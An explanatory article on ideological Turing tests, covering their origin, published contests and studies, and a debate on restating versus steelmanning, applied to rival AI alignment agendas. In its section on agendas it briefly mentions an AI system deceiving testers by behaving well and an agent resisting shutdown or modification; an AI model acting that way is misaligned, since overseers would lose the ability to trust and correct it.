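# Ideological Turing tests between rival AI alignment research agendas

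## What an ideological Turing test is and why alignment researchers use it

An ideological Turing test checks whether a person can state an opposing view as its holders would. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in June 2011, in a post on the economics website Econlib, to settle an argument about whether American liberals understand their opponents better than their opponents understand them. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have since borrowed the idea for their own disagreements, mainly about which research would do most to reduce the risk from AI.

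Caplan was answering the economist Paul Krugman. In *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, a Five Books interview, the editor Sophie Roell had asked Krugman whether liberals felt so sure of being right that they paid little attention to conservative arguments. Krugman replied that liberals do listen and can coherently explain what conservatives think, but that the reverse is not true. He said that fierce opponents of Keynesian economics could not explain a Keynesian argument, and that conservatives, when asked what liberals want, said things like liberals want everybody on trains because trains make people more open to collectivism. Krugman prefaced these claims with "In my experience", but Caplan's quotation omitted those words, and one of Caplan's readers complained that the cut made the claim bolder than Krugman had intended.

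Caplan, a libertarian, thought the reverse of Krugman's claim was true, at least among academics. He argued that nobody could get a doctorate in economics at Princeton, where he had studied, without learning Keynesian macroeconomics, but a student could easily get one without learning how a libertarian differs from a conservative. The law professor Ilya Somin agreed, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that non-liberal scholars work among liberals and meet liberal views throughout their courses, while liberal scholars can ignore the other side with few consequences.

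To find out who was right, Caplan proposed to enter a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals, all with doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians, before libertarian voters. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman, so the test compared the two men and had no pass mark. (A voter guessing at random would pick the impostor one time in six.) To keep the comparison fair, Caplan wanted to match intellectuals with intellectuals in the same field, since an economist's failure to explain a political philosopher's views would prove little. The two apparently never held the contest.

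### Turing's game and Mill's argument

The name comes from the test that Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question of whether machines can think. Before introducing the now-familiar game in which a computer tries to pass for a human, Turing described a game between people. A man and a woman send typed answers from a separate room to an interrogator, who has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Caplan's chat room is closer to the first game, in which one kind of person tries to pass for another. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) interprets even the machine version as the imitation of "a chosen human type".

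Turing and Caplan both replaced a vague question about what goes on in a mind with a count of mistaken judges, and both replacements have drawbacks. An imitator can pick up a group's vocabulary and manner without following its reasoning. Several of Caplan's readers noticed this immediately. One wrote that parroting an argument is different from understanding why people hold it, and another wrote only "Shibboleth". A third noted that someone who fully understands a view may also fail the test by sounding unconvinced.

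The idea behind the test is much older than the test. Caplan quoted John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859): "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill argued that finding the truth on any disputed question requires weighing two sets of reasons against each other. A person who cannot say what the opposing reasons are cannot weigh them, and so "has no ground for preferring either opinion", however good their own reasons are. Mill thought such a person ought to suspend judgement, but in practice follows an authority or takes the side they feel most inclined to.

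Mill also thought people should learn the other side from those who believed it and would defend it as well as they could. Hearing it from their own teachers, with refutations attached, was not enough. He exempted mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, and praised medieval school disputations for making sure that pupils understood the opinion opposed to their own. Caplan added a way for others to check whether someone had met Mill's standard.

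Caplan also drew an inference that Mill did not. He wrote that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if explaining it correctly leads almost automatically to agreement. This inference is shakier than the rest of the post. People who understand a view and find it convincing tend to adopt it, and then nobody asks them to imitate it. The remaining candidates are mostly people who were not persuaded, so their continued disagreement is partly a result of that selection.

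### Blind tests and acceptance tests

The term "ideological Turing test" now covers two exercises. In a blind test, the original form, judges who hold a view try to tell genuine statements of it from imitations without knowing who wrote them. In an acceptance test, a named writer restates a view and someone who holds it says whether the restatement is right. Nearly all the examples in AI alignment are acceptance tests.

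The looser form appeared within days of Caplan's post. A follow-up on Econlib (2011) listed two signed attempts, one by Caplan writing as a conservative and one by the economist Brad DeLong, whom Caplan described as pretending to be a follower of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. A reader objected that these were not Turing tests, since everybody knew the writers' real politics and would judge accordingly. But the signed pieces drew detailed criticism that a vote cannot provide. DeLong had set out Nozick's argument in 14 steps, and one reader went through them and reported that Nozick had not made the claims in eight of the steps and half of a ninth. (Another reader doubted that DeLong was attempting the test and took the piece for mockery.) Another comment described debates at the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, where each debater had to restate the opponent's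 position to the opponent's satisfaction. This was effectively an acceptance test, and it arose independently of Caplan.

The idea had reached LessWrong, a discussion forum where many alignment researchers write, by 25 June 2011, according to GreaterWrong's index of the forum's posts, *Ideological Turing Tests*. LessWrong still defines the test in its blind form, as pretending to hold an ideology so convincingly that outside observers cannot reliably pick out the pretender. It distinguishes the test from steelmanning, which means building the strongest version of an opposing argument whether or not its holders would recognise it. Looser usage is now common elsewhere. For example, the AI company Anthropic uses the acceptance sense in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), where it writes that its model should be able to pass the test by describing each side's views "in ways that side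 would recognize and support".

The choice of judge matters in either form. A reader of Caplan's first post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool fellow liberals far more easily than conservatives. The same problem could affect designs such as the one in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), where participants try to persuade an external judge that they sincerely hold the opposing position. If the judge doesn't hold that position, success may only mean that the participant matched an outsider's idea of it.

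An acceptance test is easier to pass than a blind one. The proponent (the person who holds the view) knows who wrote the restatement and may be polite about it. The proponent also has no genuine statement to compare it with, and may accept a vague summary because nothing in it is false. One proponent may also accept what a colleague on the same project would reject. However, a proponent can point to the sentence that went wrong and say what should replace it, which leaves a record of what the writer misunderstood. An acceptance test also suits a small field like alignment, where a blind test would need several believers in an agenda willing to write for it, and judges who could not guess the authors from their style.

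### Three agendas and the beliefs behind them

In alignment, a research agenda is a programme of work together with the reasons for thinking it reduces risk from AI. Researchers disagree over agendas partly because the systems they worry about most do not exist yet, so nobody can try each approach on them and compare the results. They are also not always sure how opinion is divided. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that people had very different ideas of where the alignment community stood on the questions polled. Most of the restatements alignment researchers have attempted concern one of the following three agendas.

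Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside a trained neural network. Engineers design how a network learns but do not specify what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The work looks most urgent to people who believe that good behaviour in tests cannot establish safety, because a deceptive system would also behave well. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) contains a strong version of this belief, that alignment concerns what a model is optimising for and so "cannot be fully established without interpretability". Proponents differ over how much understanding they need. Some aim for a complete account of how a network works, while others want lightweight tools that can detect a hidden goal now, for reasons summarised in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*.

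Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Researchers pursue it because they believe that developers train AI on human judgements of its work, and that those judgements will stop being reliable as the work exceeds the judges' abilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the problem as how an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system whose reasoning it cannot reproduce. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains one proposal, which is to split a hard evaluation into simpler parts that people can supervise and then recombine. Another is to have AI systems debate until the dispute comes down to a point that a human judge can settle. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), leading developers increasingly use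 AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using the protocols from this literature in production.

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what reasoning, goals and agency are, which its proponents think should come before anyone tries to build safe advanced AI. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes questions such as what it would mean, precisely enough to measure, for a system to have a goal or a belief, and how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. *Expert Survey* (2025) describes a related topic, embedded agency, the study of agents that must reason about themselves as part of the world they act in. Proponents believe that people cannot reliably give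 a powerful system a safe goal until someone can say what it means to have a goal, and that trial and error will not reveal this gap in understanding in time. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes one such concern, that an agent pursuing a goal has reason to resist being switched off or modified. It counts 6 agendas that address this concern, compared with 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values.

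Each of these beliefs is a crux, meaning that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion. A researcher who came to think that behavioural tests were good enough would lose the main reason for ranking interpretability first. The beliefs also supply objections to the rival agendas. An advocate of interpretability can say that an overseer who sees only outputs can be deceived. An advocate of scalable oversight can answer that no human could read the inside of a large network without help from an AI, which would itself need overseeing.

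### A check on self-serving judgement

Alignment researchers very often believe that the problem they work on is the most important one. Some will have compared the problems before choosing, and will be right. Others may be so well suited to their specialty that it is the best use of their own time, even though another problem matters more. And some will be rationalising, because they have spent years on a skill, their friends and funding depend on it, and it is comfortable to believe that it matters most. All of them can sincerely give the same arguments, and they may not know which group they belong to. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, compiled by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, concedes that its map of the field is probably biased towards the areas its compiler knew best. Experience can presumably bias a researcher's ranking of problems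 in the same way.

Mill's argument suggests checking whether researchers can describe a rival agenda in a way its proponents would accept. A claim that interpretability matters more than agent foundations requires an estimate of what agent foundations would achieve if its proponents were right. Suppose an interpretability researcher describes agent foundations as an attempt to prove theorems about today's neural networks, and its proponents reply that they are not attempting this. The researcher has then ranked interpretability above something that nobody proposes. The ranking may still be correct, but it doesn't rest on a proper comparison of the two agendas. The same problem can arise when funders set priorities, and their choices decide which agendas can hire.

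This follows only if the reader is at fault for the failure. Proponents sometimes explain themselves badly or share their main reasons only in private conversation, and then even a fair-minded reader will fail. The test also doesn't apply to researchers who claim only to be good at interpretability, because they aren't ranking agendas. It doesn't apply to someone who openly defers to another person's comparison either, though it does apply to whoever made that comparison.

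Passing an ideological Turing test proves much less than failing one. Suppose an interpretability researcher and an agent-foundations researcher each restate the other's case to the other's full satisfaction, but each still believes their own work matters most. Both have passed and at least one of them is wrong, so passing cannot show that a researcher has ranked the agendas correctly. It also cannot show what motivates the ranking, since a fluent, well-read person can describe a rival's argument accurately and then dismiss it for career reasons.

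Describing a view and weighing it are separate abilities. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should give the best case for most political viewpoints and avoid volunteering political opinions, so a model that fully followed them would describe every side well without choosing one. A researcher has to choose what to work on, and a restatement of a rival's argument doesn't show how much weight the researcher gave it in making that choice.

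## Blind contests and controlled studies: how often people pass

People can often write a short statement of a view they reject that people who hold the view mistake for a genuine one. Judges did no better than guessing in a 2015 contest about vegetarianism and in a 2019 experiment with American Democrats and Republicans. In some contests between atheists and Christians, the best impostors were more convincing than the sincere believers. However, these judges all read prepared text and could not ask questions, which probably made passing easier than in the live exchange Caplan proposed.

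### Hawks and doves

Psychologists ran something close to an ideological Turing test almost 40 years before Caplan named it. Econlib (2013) quotes Clark McCauley's account of the experiment, by Dawes, Singer and Lemons (1972). The researchers asked students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others that a typical dove would endorse. They then asked new groups of hawks and doves whether they agreed with the statements meant to represent their own side's view, some of which their opponents had written.

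Both groups rejected more imitations than genuine statements, mostly for being too extreme, but the differences were small. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 statements that doves had written for them and 11 of the 40 that other hawks had written. Doves rejected 9 of 40 by hawks and 8 of 40 by other doves. McCauley concluded that doves significantly exaggerated how extreme the typical hawk was, while hawks barely exaggerated. That conclusion looks too strong if each statement counts as one observation, because a gap of 5 in 40 could easily arise by chance. Hawks also rejected more than a quarter of the genuine hawk statements, so even a perfect imitator could not have expected them to accept everything.

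Dawes and colleagues suggested that people may exaggerate because they disregard signs that an opponent is moderate, which are harder to absorb, or because an extreme position is easier to dismiss. An Econlib reader suggested another reason, that the people outsiders call hawks may differ from the people who call themselves hawks. An outsider could then describe a real group accurately and still fail. This could easily happen with research agendas, because their boundaries are vague.

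### Atheists and Christians

Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, organised a much larger contest in 2011. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, she recruited 15 participants, who answered four questions as atheists and then four as Christians. Nearly everyone therefore wrote one honest entry and one imitation. Readers rated each entry on a four-point scale from atheist to Christian. To win a round, an impostor needed an average rating in the third of the scale nearest the position they were imitating.

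Three of the eight Christians won the atheist round. According to the results on Patheos, the website that hosted Libresco's blog, 94%, 87% and 80% of the atheist judges thought these three were probably or definitely atheists. The most convincing genuine atheist, Libresco herself, reached 71%. The published scores average about 61% for the eight Christians and 56% for the six atheists, so the judges found the imitations slightly more believable than the genuine atheists' entries. (One other participant counted as both atheist and Christian.) The imitators' scores varied widely, though, and two of the Christians convinced only 28% and 25% of the judges.

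The atheists did worse in the other direction. Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* (2012) reports that Libresco was the only one of the six to win, convincing 78% of the 93 Christian judges, while two other atheists managed 27% and 23%. The average was 49% for the atheists and 58% for the genuine Christians. Only one genuine Christian met the standard for a win, and she had also been the most convincing "atheist" in the previous round. Another genuine Christian convinced just 30% of her fellow believers. (Libresco became a Catholic the following year.)

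Later contests also had a few convincing impostors and several unconvincing ones. In Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012), two atheists convinced 68% and 60% of the Christian judges, and the next best atheist convinced 38%. The top three entries, all by sincere Christians, scored between 85% and 88%. In Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013), two Catholics outscored all five genuine atheists, and 74% and 70% of atheist judges rated them likely or very likely atheist. The other three Christians had the lowest scores.

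Libresco later blamed her own questions for the Christians' success in 2011, saying the ones for the atheist round were dull and easy to guess. Some judges also relied on poor clues. One Catholic did well partly because many atheists assumed no Christian would enjoy a particular webcomic. In 2013 Libresco wondered how many votes the winner had gained by mentioning "System 1" and "System 2", psychologists' names for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

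The participants were also unusually well prepared. Patheos' *[Turing 2013] Answer Key* (2013) describes an atheist who had converted to Catholicism at school and left two years later, another raised as a liberal Protestant, and a third married to an evangelical Christian. Such people may have remembered the opposing view, or heard it daily at home, instead of having to work it out from its defenders' writing. An alignment researcher who used to work on a rival agenda would have the same advantage.

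In 2012 Libresco gave each entry its own survey, and the number of judges fell sharply as readers got tired. She explained in *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (Patheos, 2012) that a single long survey would have let her track each judge's accuracy but would have put many people off. She also hoped to replace the essays with chat logs, which would have brought the contest closer to Caplan's design.

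### Contests among LessWrong readers

In August 2015 a LessWrong member ran a blind test on vegetarianism. He chose diet because it divided the forum's readers fairly evenly. The test had 13 short entries, some genuine and some imitations. Fifty-three judges, 43 from the forum and 10 from a local discussion group, estimated the probability that each entry was genuine. 51.1% of their judgements were correct, about what guessing would produce. They gave the impostors an average credibility of 59% and the genuine writers 55%. No impostor averaged below 49%, and vegetarian judges were no better than omnivores at spotting false vegetarians.

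The judges were also overconfident. The organiser used a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and gives zero to anyone who answers 50% every time. The average score was −543, and only 8 of the 53 judges finished above zero. The answer form was partly responsible, because it offered only multiples of ten. One judge said they chose 40% or 60% when they had hardly any idea.

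Views on diet may be easy to fake. One participant argued that vegetarianism is not a whole worldview, since changing one or two opinions about health, taste or the importance of animal suffering could turn a meat-eater into a vegetarian. An alignment agenda usually depends on a longer chain of technical claims, and an impostor could get any of them wrong. This contest also had only 13 entries, though 53 people judged them, so the result is better evidence about those entries than about LessWrong readers in general.

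*Ideological Turing Test* (Fox, 2018) describes a spoken version that LessWrong groups in Tel Aviv and Jerusalem tried in February 2018. Each speaker argued for a position for 90 seconds and against it for another 90, with 20 seconds to prepare each time. The audience then voted on whether each speech was convincing and what the speaker really believed. One topic was "AI foom", the idea that an AI system could improve itself so quickly that it soon far exceeded human abilities. Fox gave no pass rates, but noticed two difficulties that would also affect alignment researchers. Most players preferred to make the best argument they could instead of imitating a believer. Also, the audience had nothing to guess when it already knew a speaker's opinion, and the topics on which it didn't were usually less controversial.

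### Reasons about veganism, vaccines and Brexit

The amateur contests depended on volunteers and on whoever happened to vote. Brand, Brady and Stafford used a more controlled design in *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 600 people online, 100 from each side of three disputes in Britain: veganism, COVID-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each participant imagined chatting with a partner on their own side and wrote three reasons that partner might give, then did the same for a partner on the other side.

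A separate group of 1,200 people, 200 from each side of each dispute, then rated the reasons on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each rater saw 60 reasons, and ten people from each side rated each reason. Raters did not know which side a writer was on. The data date from March to May 2022, according to Stafford's slides *Understanding the reasons for vaccine hesitancy* (2026).

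Before anyone rated the reasons, the researchers put them all into the first person and removed sarcasm and insults. One writer, for example, had called vaccine opponents idiots who thought they would become magnetic, but the raters saw only a first-person statement of that belief. This was a sensible way to test whether people knew the other side's reasons, but it also removed clues that would have exposed some writers immediately in a chat room.

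Brand and colleagues set two standards for passing. Under the absolute standard, an imitated reason passed if someone who held the view rated it "agree" or "strongly agree" (6 or 7 on the scale). Under the relative standard, it passed if its rating was at least the average that people who held the view gave their own side's genuine reasons, rounded to the nearest whole point.

| Writers and the side they imitated | Average rating of genuine reasons | Average rating of imitations | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
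|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans as vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters as opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents as supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers as Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers as Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

People preferred their own side's genuine reasons in all six comparisons, but usually only slightly. The gap was widest for vaccines, at 0.57 and 0.75 points. Under the relative standard, neither side of any dispute was clearly better at imitating the other.

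The pass rates depend heavily on the standard, as the first row of the table shows. Non-vegans gave even genuine reasons for eating animal products an average rating of only 4.49. That rounds to 4, which means "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation could pass with a neutral rating from a non-vegan reader. An average of 4.50 would have rounded to 5, and fewer imitations would have passed.

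The published results also don't include a pass rate for genuine reasons. The relative standard uses the average genuine rating, so many genuine reasons must have fallen short of it too. A 64% pass rate for imitations would be excellent if 70% of genuine reasons passed, but rather poor if 95% did. Brand and colleagues leave open whether their figures show surprising success or surprising failure. The average ratings are easier to interpret, and they suggest that the imitations were slightly worse than the genuine reasons.

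The task was also fairly easy. Brand and colleagues asked for reasons an opponent might give rather than the opponent's best argument, because they think open-mindedness involves knowing the variety of reasons people actually have. A writer could pass by naming a common reason without knowing how its holders would defend it. Similarly, someone could pass as a supporter of interpretability research by writing that a deceptive system might behave well in tests, without knowing how interpretability is supposed to detect one.

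Before writing, participants in the veganism and Brexit groups had also rated their opponents' reasons, intelligence and morals. Those who passed thought better of their opponents than those who failed. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative standard, the figures were 58% and 56%. Much of the gap under the absolute standard probably reflects which side people were on, because non-vegans passed that standard far more often and may have had fewer moral objections to vegans than vegans had to them. Since the ratings came first, the study cannot show whether writing the other side's reasons changed participants' opinions of their opponents.

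Brand and colleagues predicted that people who spent more time researching a topic, or discussing it with opponents, would pass more often, but they found no evidence for this. Under the absolute standard for veganism, people who did more of either were less likely to pass. They warn that vegans probably discuss veganism more than non-vegans do, which could explain that result, and that people may report their own habits inaccurately. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that alignment researchers can state a rival agenda's case just because they have spent years arguing with its proponents.

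### Democrats and Republicans

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, ran a test closer to Caplan's, in which readers had to decide who was pretending (*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Experimental History). They asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers had to lie, and offered a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 Democrats and Republicans each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, earning up to $4 for correct answers.

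The readers performed at about chance. Mastroianni and his colleagues measured this with *d′* ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to give one answer. If *H* is the share of real statements that a reader calls real, and *F* is the share of fake statements that the reader calls real, then

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*,

where *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A reader who calls 80% of both kinds real is trusting but has no ability to discriminate, and scores zero. A reader who calls 69% of the real statements and 31% of the fake ones real scores about 1. The readers in this study scored close to zero and tended to call too many statements real.

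Democrats and Republicans were no better at telling real members from impostors in their own party than in the other. Readers who felt more confident were not more accurate. Writers could not predict how convincing their own statements would be. Committed partisans imitated the other side just as well as moderates did.

However, the fake statements differed from the real ones in ways that human readers missed. Nichols trained a statistical model that could tell them apart about 70% of the time, and later did better by adding a language model called BERT. The writers fooled ordinary party supporters who were reading quickly for a small reward, but more attentive judges might have caught some of them.

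Mastroianni mentions a contrary result by Mike Yeomans, who found that people did a poor job of pretending to support or oppose Obamacare. Mastroianni suggests that the results may differ because of the issue, or because Yeomans asked people to list arguments instead of writing a whole statement. Brand and colleagues also asked for lists, and their writers did fairly well, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

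### What a short written pass proves

An impostor has few chances to make a mistake in a short entry. One of Mastroianni's readers pointed out that nobody could tell from the sentence "I am a Republican" whether its author was one, and asked why a paragraph should be much different. A hundred words is enough to state a party's best-known positions, which most Americans have heard many times. Mastroianni agreed that 1,000 words might expose more impostors, but thought sincere writers might also struggle to stay convincing for that long.

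Readers sometimes mistake sincere entries for fakes. In Amptoons' *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, a blogger who supports social justice activism describes entering a contest between its supporters and opponents. 75% of readers believed the blogger's false entry, the second-best result among the impostors, but the blogger's sincere entry tied for the most suspicious of those by genuine supporters. The blogger thought the sincere entry might have been too short and hurried. If judges reject sincere entries for being brief, they are partly judging effort or style.

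Style can also make an entry look genuine. Someone who tried an online version of Mastroianni's test marked one statement as real before finishing it, because it was long and rambling and contained a specific local story. An alignment researcher might likewise recognise a colleague's favourite examples, or trust an entry because it used the right technical terms. An organiser could reduce this problem by editing all entries into a common style, as Brand and colleagues partly did.

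Live questions would test more than a prepared statement can. A judge could ask someone claiming to be an interpretability researcher what result would persuade them to give up the agenda, or how anyone could check an explanation of a network with billions of parts. Someone who had memorised a summary would probably struggle with both. But questions can expose people for irrelevant reasons. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2011) that he would be easy to catch with questions about current events, politicians or sport, or with anything that required a political mood he did not share. Being caught this way would not show that he misunderstood his opponents' arguments. Mastroianni wondered whether everyone would look suspicious under questioning.

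Language models have since made the unsupervised written test much less informative. Mastroianni's team collected its data in 2019, and Brand and colleagues finished in the spring of 2022, both before ChatGPT existed. A participant today can ask a model to write as a committed supporter of almost any view, then submit the result. A pass then shows that the text is convincing, but not that the participant understands the view. Acceptance tests have the same weakness, since a proponent can approve a restatement that its supposed writer could not explain.

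Mastroianni's team also had GPT-4 judge 48 of the statements in May 2024, and it accepted too many as real, even more than the human readers had. GPT-4 is an early model, so its performance is little evidence of what current ones could do. The programs that did detect impostors had learned from hundreds of statements whose true authorship the researchers knew, and nobody has a comparable collection for alignment agendas. A simpler precaution would be to have people write under supervision or speak with little preparation, as in the 2018 game, and then answer questions.

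### How well alignment researchers predict one another

GreaterWrong's index of LessWrong posts about ideological Turing tests, which runs to November 2025, lists no blind contest between alignment agendas. The closest thing to a measurement is a survey by AE Studio, a company that works on alignment. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked roughly 125 alignment researchers how far they agreed with various statements, and then how far they thought the alignment community agreed, so the researchers' views could be compared with their guesses about their colleagues' views.

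The respondents were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. They correctly expected the most enthusiasm for interpretability and for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Practical methods for changing a model's behaviour came next, followed by plans to have AI solve the alignment problem, and then theoretical work.

They were much worse at predicting some of the beliefs behind those choices. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) within five years, but thought the community did. They also thought their colleagues saw progress in AI capabilities as incompatible with progress in alignment, when most did not. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much the community valued high intelligence compared with qualities such as working hard and getting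 on with others.

These mistakes matter because a belief about timing can determine which agenda someone supports. Someone who expects powerful AI within five years has a reason to prefer methods that work on current systems, while someone who expects to have decades can more easily justify slow theoretical work. A researcher could therefore know how popular each agenda was and still be wrong about why people support it. The survey questions also covered the community as a whole, so the results cannot show whether interpretability researchers understand agent-foundations researchers. Berg and colleagues recruited almost all the respondents through LessWrong, and views on timing may have changed considerably since 2024. CaML's more recent polls measure people's own views, not their predictions of other people's views.

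### How many judges a small field would need

A blind test between two agendas would face a statistical problem even if everyone wrote honestly and without help. Suppose an interpretability researcher writes a case for agent foundations, and ten agent-foundations researchers each see it beside a genuine one and try to pick the imitation. If they cannot tell the difference, each has a 50% chance of being right. The usual rule is to conclude that the judges can detect the imitation only if guessing would produce a score at least as good as theirs less than 5% of the time.

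If ten judges guess at random, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong guesses. Of these, 45 contain exactly eight right answers, 10 contain nine, and 1 contains ten. The probability of eight or more is 56/1,024, or 5.5%, which is just too high. The probability of nine or more is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. So at least nine judges must be right before the organiser can say the imitation has failed.

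Now suppose that the imitation is noticeably flawed, and each judge has a 70% chance of spotting it. The probability that nine or more succeed is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.15.

The impostor therefore "passes" about 85% of the time, even though the judges can tell the difference. By the same calculation, a larger panel would help.

| Judges | Right answers needed | Chance of reaching this by guessing | Chance of catching an impostor whom each judge spots 70% of the time |
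|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 42% |
| 40 | 26 | 4.0% | 81% |

Forty qualified judges would be hard to find within a specialised agenda, particularly if none of them may recognise either writer's style. Ten judges comparing four pairs each would also produce 40 answers, but the answers would not be independent. A judge's four answers could all be right or all be wrong depending on whether the judge noticed one odd habit in the impostor's writing.

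The organiser could instead put the burden of proof on the impostor, who would pass only if the result ruled out a 70% detection rate. With ten judges, this means at most four may identify the imitation, which would happen less than 5% of the time if each had a 70% chance of doing so. The usual rule lets most flawed imitations through with this few judges, but under the stricter rule even a perfect imitation, which judges could only guess at, would pass just 38% of the time.

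## The dispute over restating an argument or improving it

People who write about alignment disagree about how often to attempt an ideological Turing test, even an informal one. Some think opponents should normally state each other's views accurately and only occasionally steelman them, which means improving the argument. Others think the reverse, because improving an argument may help people find out what is true, while restating it only reports what an opponent believes.

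### The case for restating

Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for restating in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022). He thought people who disagree should mostly try to learn about the subject, look for cruxes and try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests (ITTs). Passing meant describing someone's beliefs and reasoning correctly. It did not require imitating their jargon or way of speaking, so his version is closer to an acceptance test than to Caplan's chat room.

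Bensinger mainly argued that what a person believes is a question of fact. Someone who describes that person's view but replaces a mistaken belief with a better one no longer answers that question, and will find it harder to notice the mistake or make sense of what the person does. He objected even more strongly to "charity", because people use the word both for being friendly and for describing others accurately. These aims can conflict, since an accurate description may have to include the least plausible things a person believes.

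Bensinger also collected earlier remarks by others, beginning with a 2016 post against steelmanning by the blogger Ozy Brennan. The economics blogger Noah Smith credits Brennan with the point that critics of an idea are unreliable guides to its best version, and gives an example in *Against steelmanning*. Smith opposes mass deportation. If he tried to make an honest case for it, he might say it would leave room for much more legal immigration, but most of its supporters probably don't want that. In 2017 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of alignment research, made a similar complaint that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

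Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, commented on Brennan's post that the ideological Turing test, not steelmanning, is the tool for communication. He thought steelmanning was for people who had met an idea only in a garbled form, such as the alternative-medicine writer Deepak Chopra's version of quantum mechanics, and wondered what a competent believer might think. He also thought people could openly reject an opponent's reason for a claim but grant the claim for another reason. But the opponent might refuse the offer because later conclusions depended on the original reason.

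This could easily happen between research agendas. Suppose an interpretability researcher grants that agent foundations is worth funding because it trains good mathematicians. An agent-foundations researcher cannot simply accept this, because their next claim is that the work should come before anyone builds powerful AI, and that reason does not support it.

### The case for improving

Zack Davis, a programmer who writes on LessWrong, argued in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (Davis, 2024) that Bensinger had it backwards. The test measures how well people understand someone else's picture of the world, but Davis is usually more interested in the world itself. He admitted that he could not pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, but thought this was basically fine because he already had strong reasons to doubt both and didn't have time to learn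 more.

Davis also did not want critics to have to pass a test on his views before criticising them, since he would then hear about fewer of his mistakes. When someone made a flawed objection, he preferred to repair it and see whether the repaired version exposed a real problem. He compared this to programming, where people often change a colleague's suggestion before accepting it. He quoted Steven Kaas, who wrote in 2008 that people interested in producing truth will fix their opponents' arguments for them. In a later review of his own post, Davis complained that LessWrong had since reversed this advice on the authority of Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, which is a little unfair because both had given reasons.

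Davis still saw the test as a remedy for conversations that had gone wrong, either because an opponent kept misrepresenting a view or because someone's "improved" argument was worse than the original.

Davis's example of extrasensory perception doesn't transfer well to alignment. He can ignore its believers because he has already ruled the idea out, but a researcher who ranks interpretability above agent foundations is comparing two plausible agendas and needs to understand the one they rank lower. The programming analogy also has a weakness, since programmers can test revised code by running it and there is no equivalent test for a revised argument. Davis is right, however, that passing should not be a condition for criticising, because a critic can help by finding an error in a proof without knowing why anyone wanted the theorem.

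*In favor of steelmanning* (jp, 2023) recommends both restating an argument and steelmanning it, at different times. jp imagines someone who feels sad and doesn't much like dogs, and whose friend suggests getting one. Restating the friend's case would focus on how joyful dogs are, which doesn't persuade the listener. But the friend also says that their dog lies next to them and makes the house feel less empty, and the listener realises that they should get a cat. The friend never argued for a cat, and jp compares this kind of steelman to fan fiction. jp therefore suggests restating during a conversation, steelmanning afterwards, and telling people which one they are hearing.

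Even in jp's example, the improvement depended on an accurate account of the original, since the listener could think of the cat only because they had correctly heard the remark about the empty house. One reader also asked why anyone should construct a stronger version of an argument when they could look up one that somebody had already written.

### Improving an argument one has misunderstood

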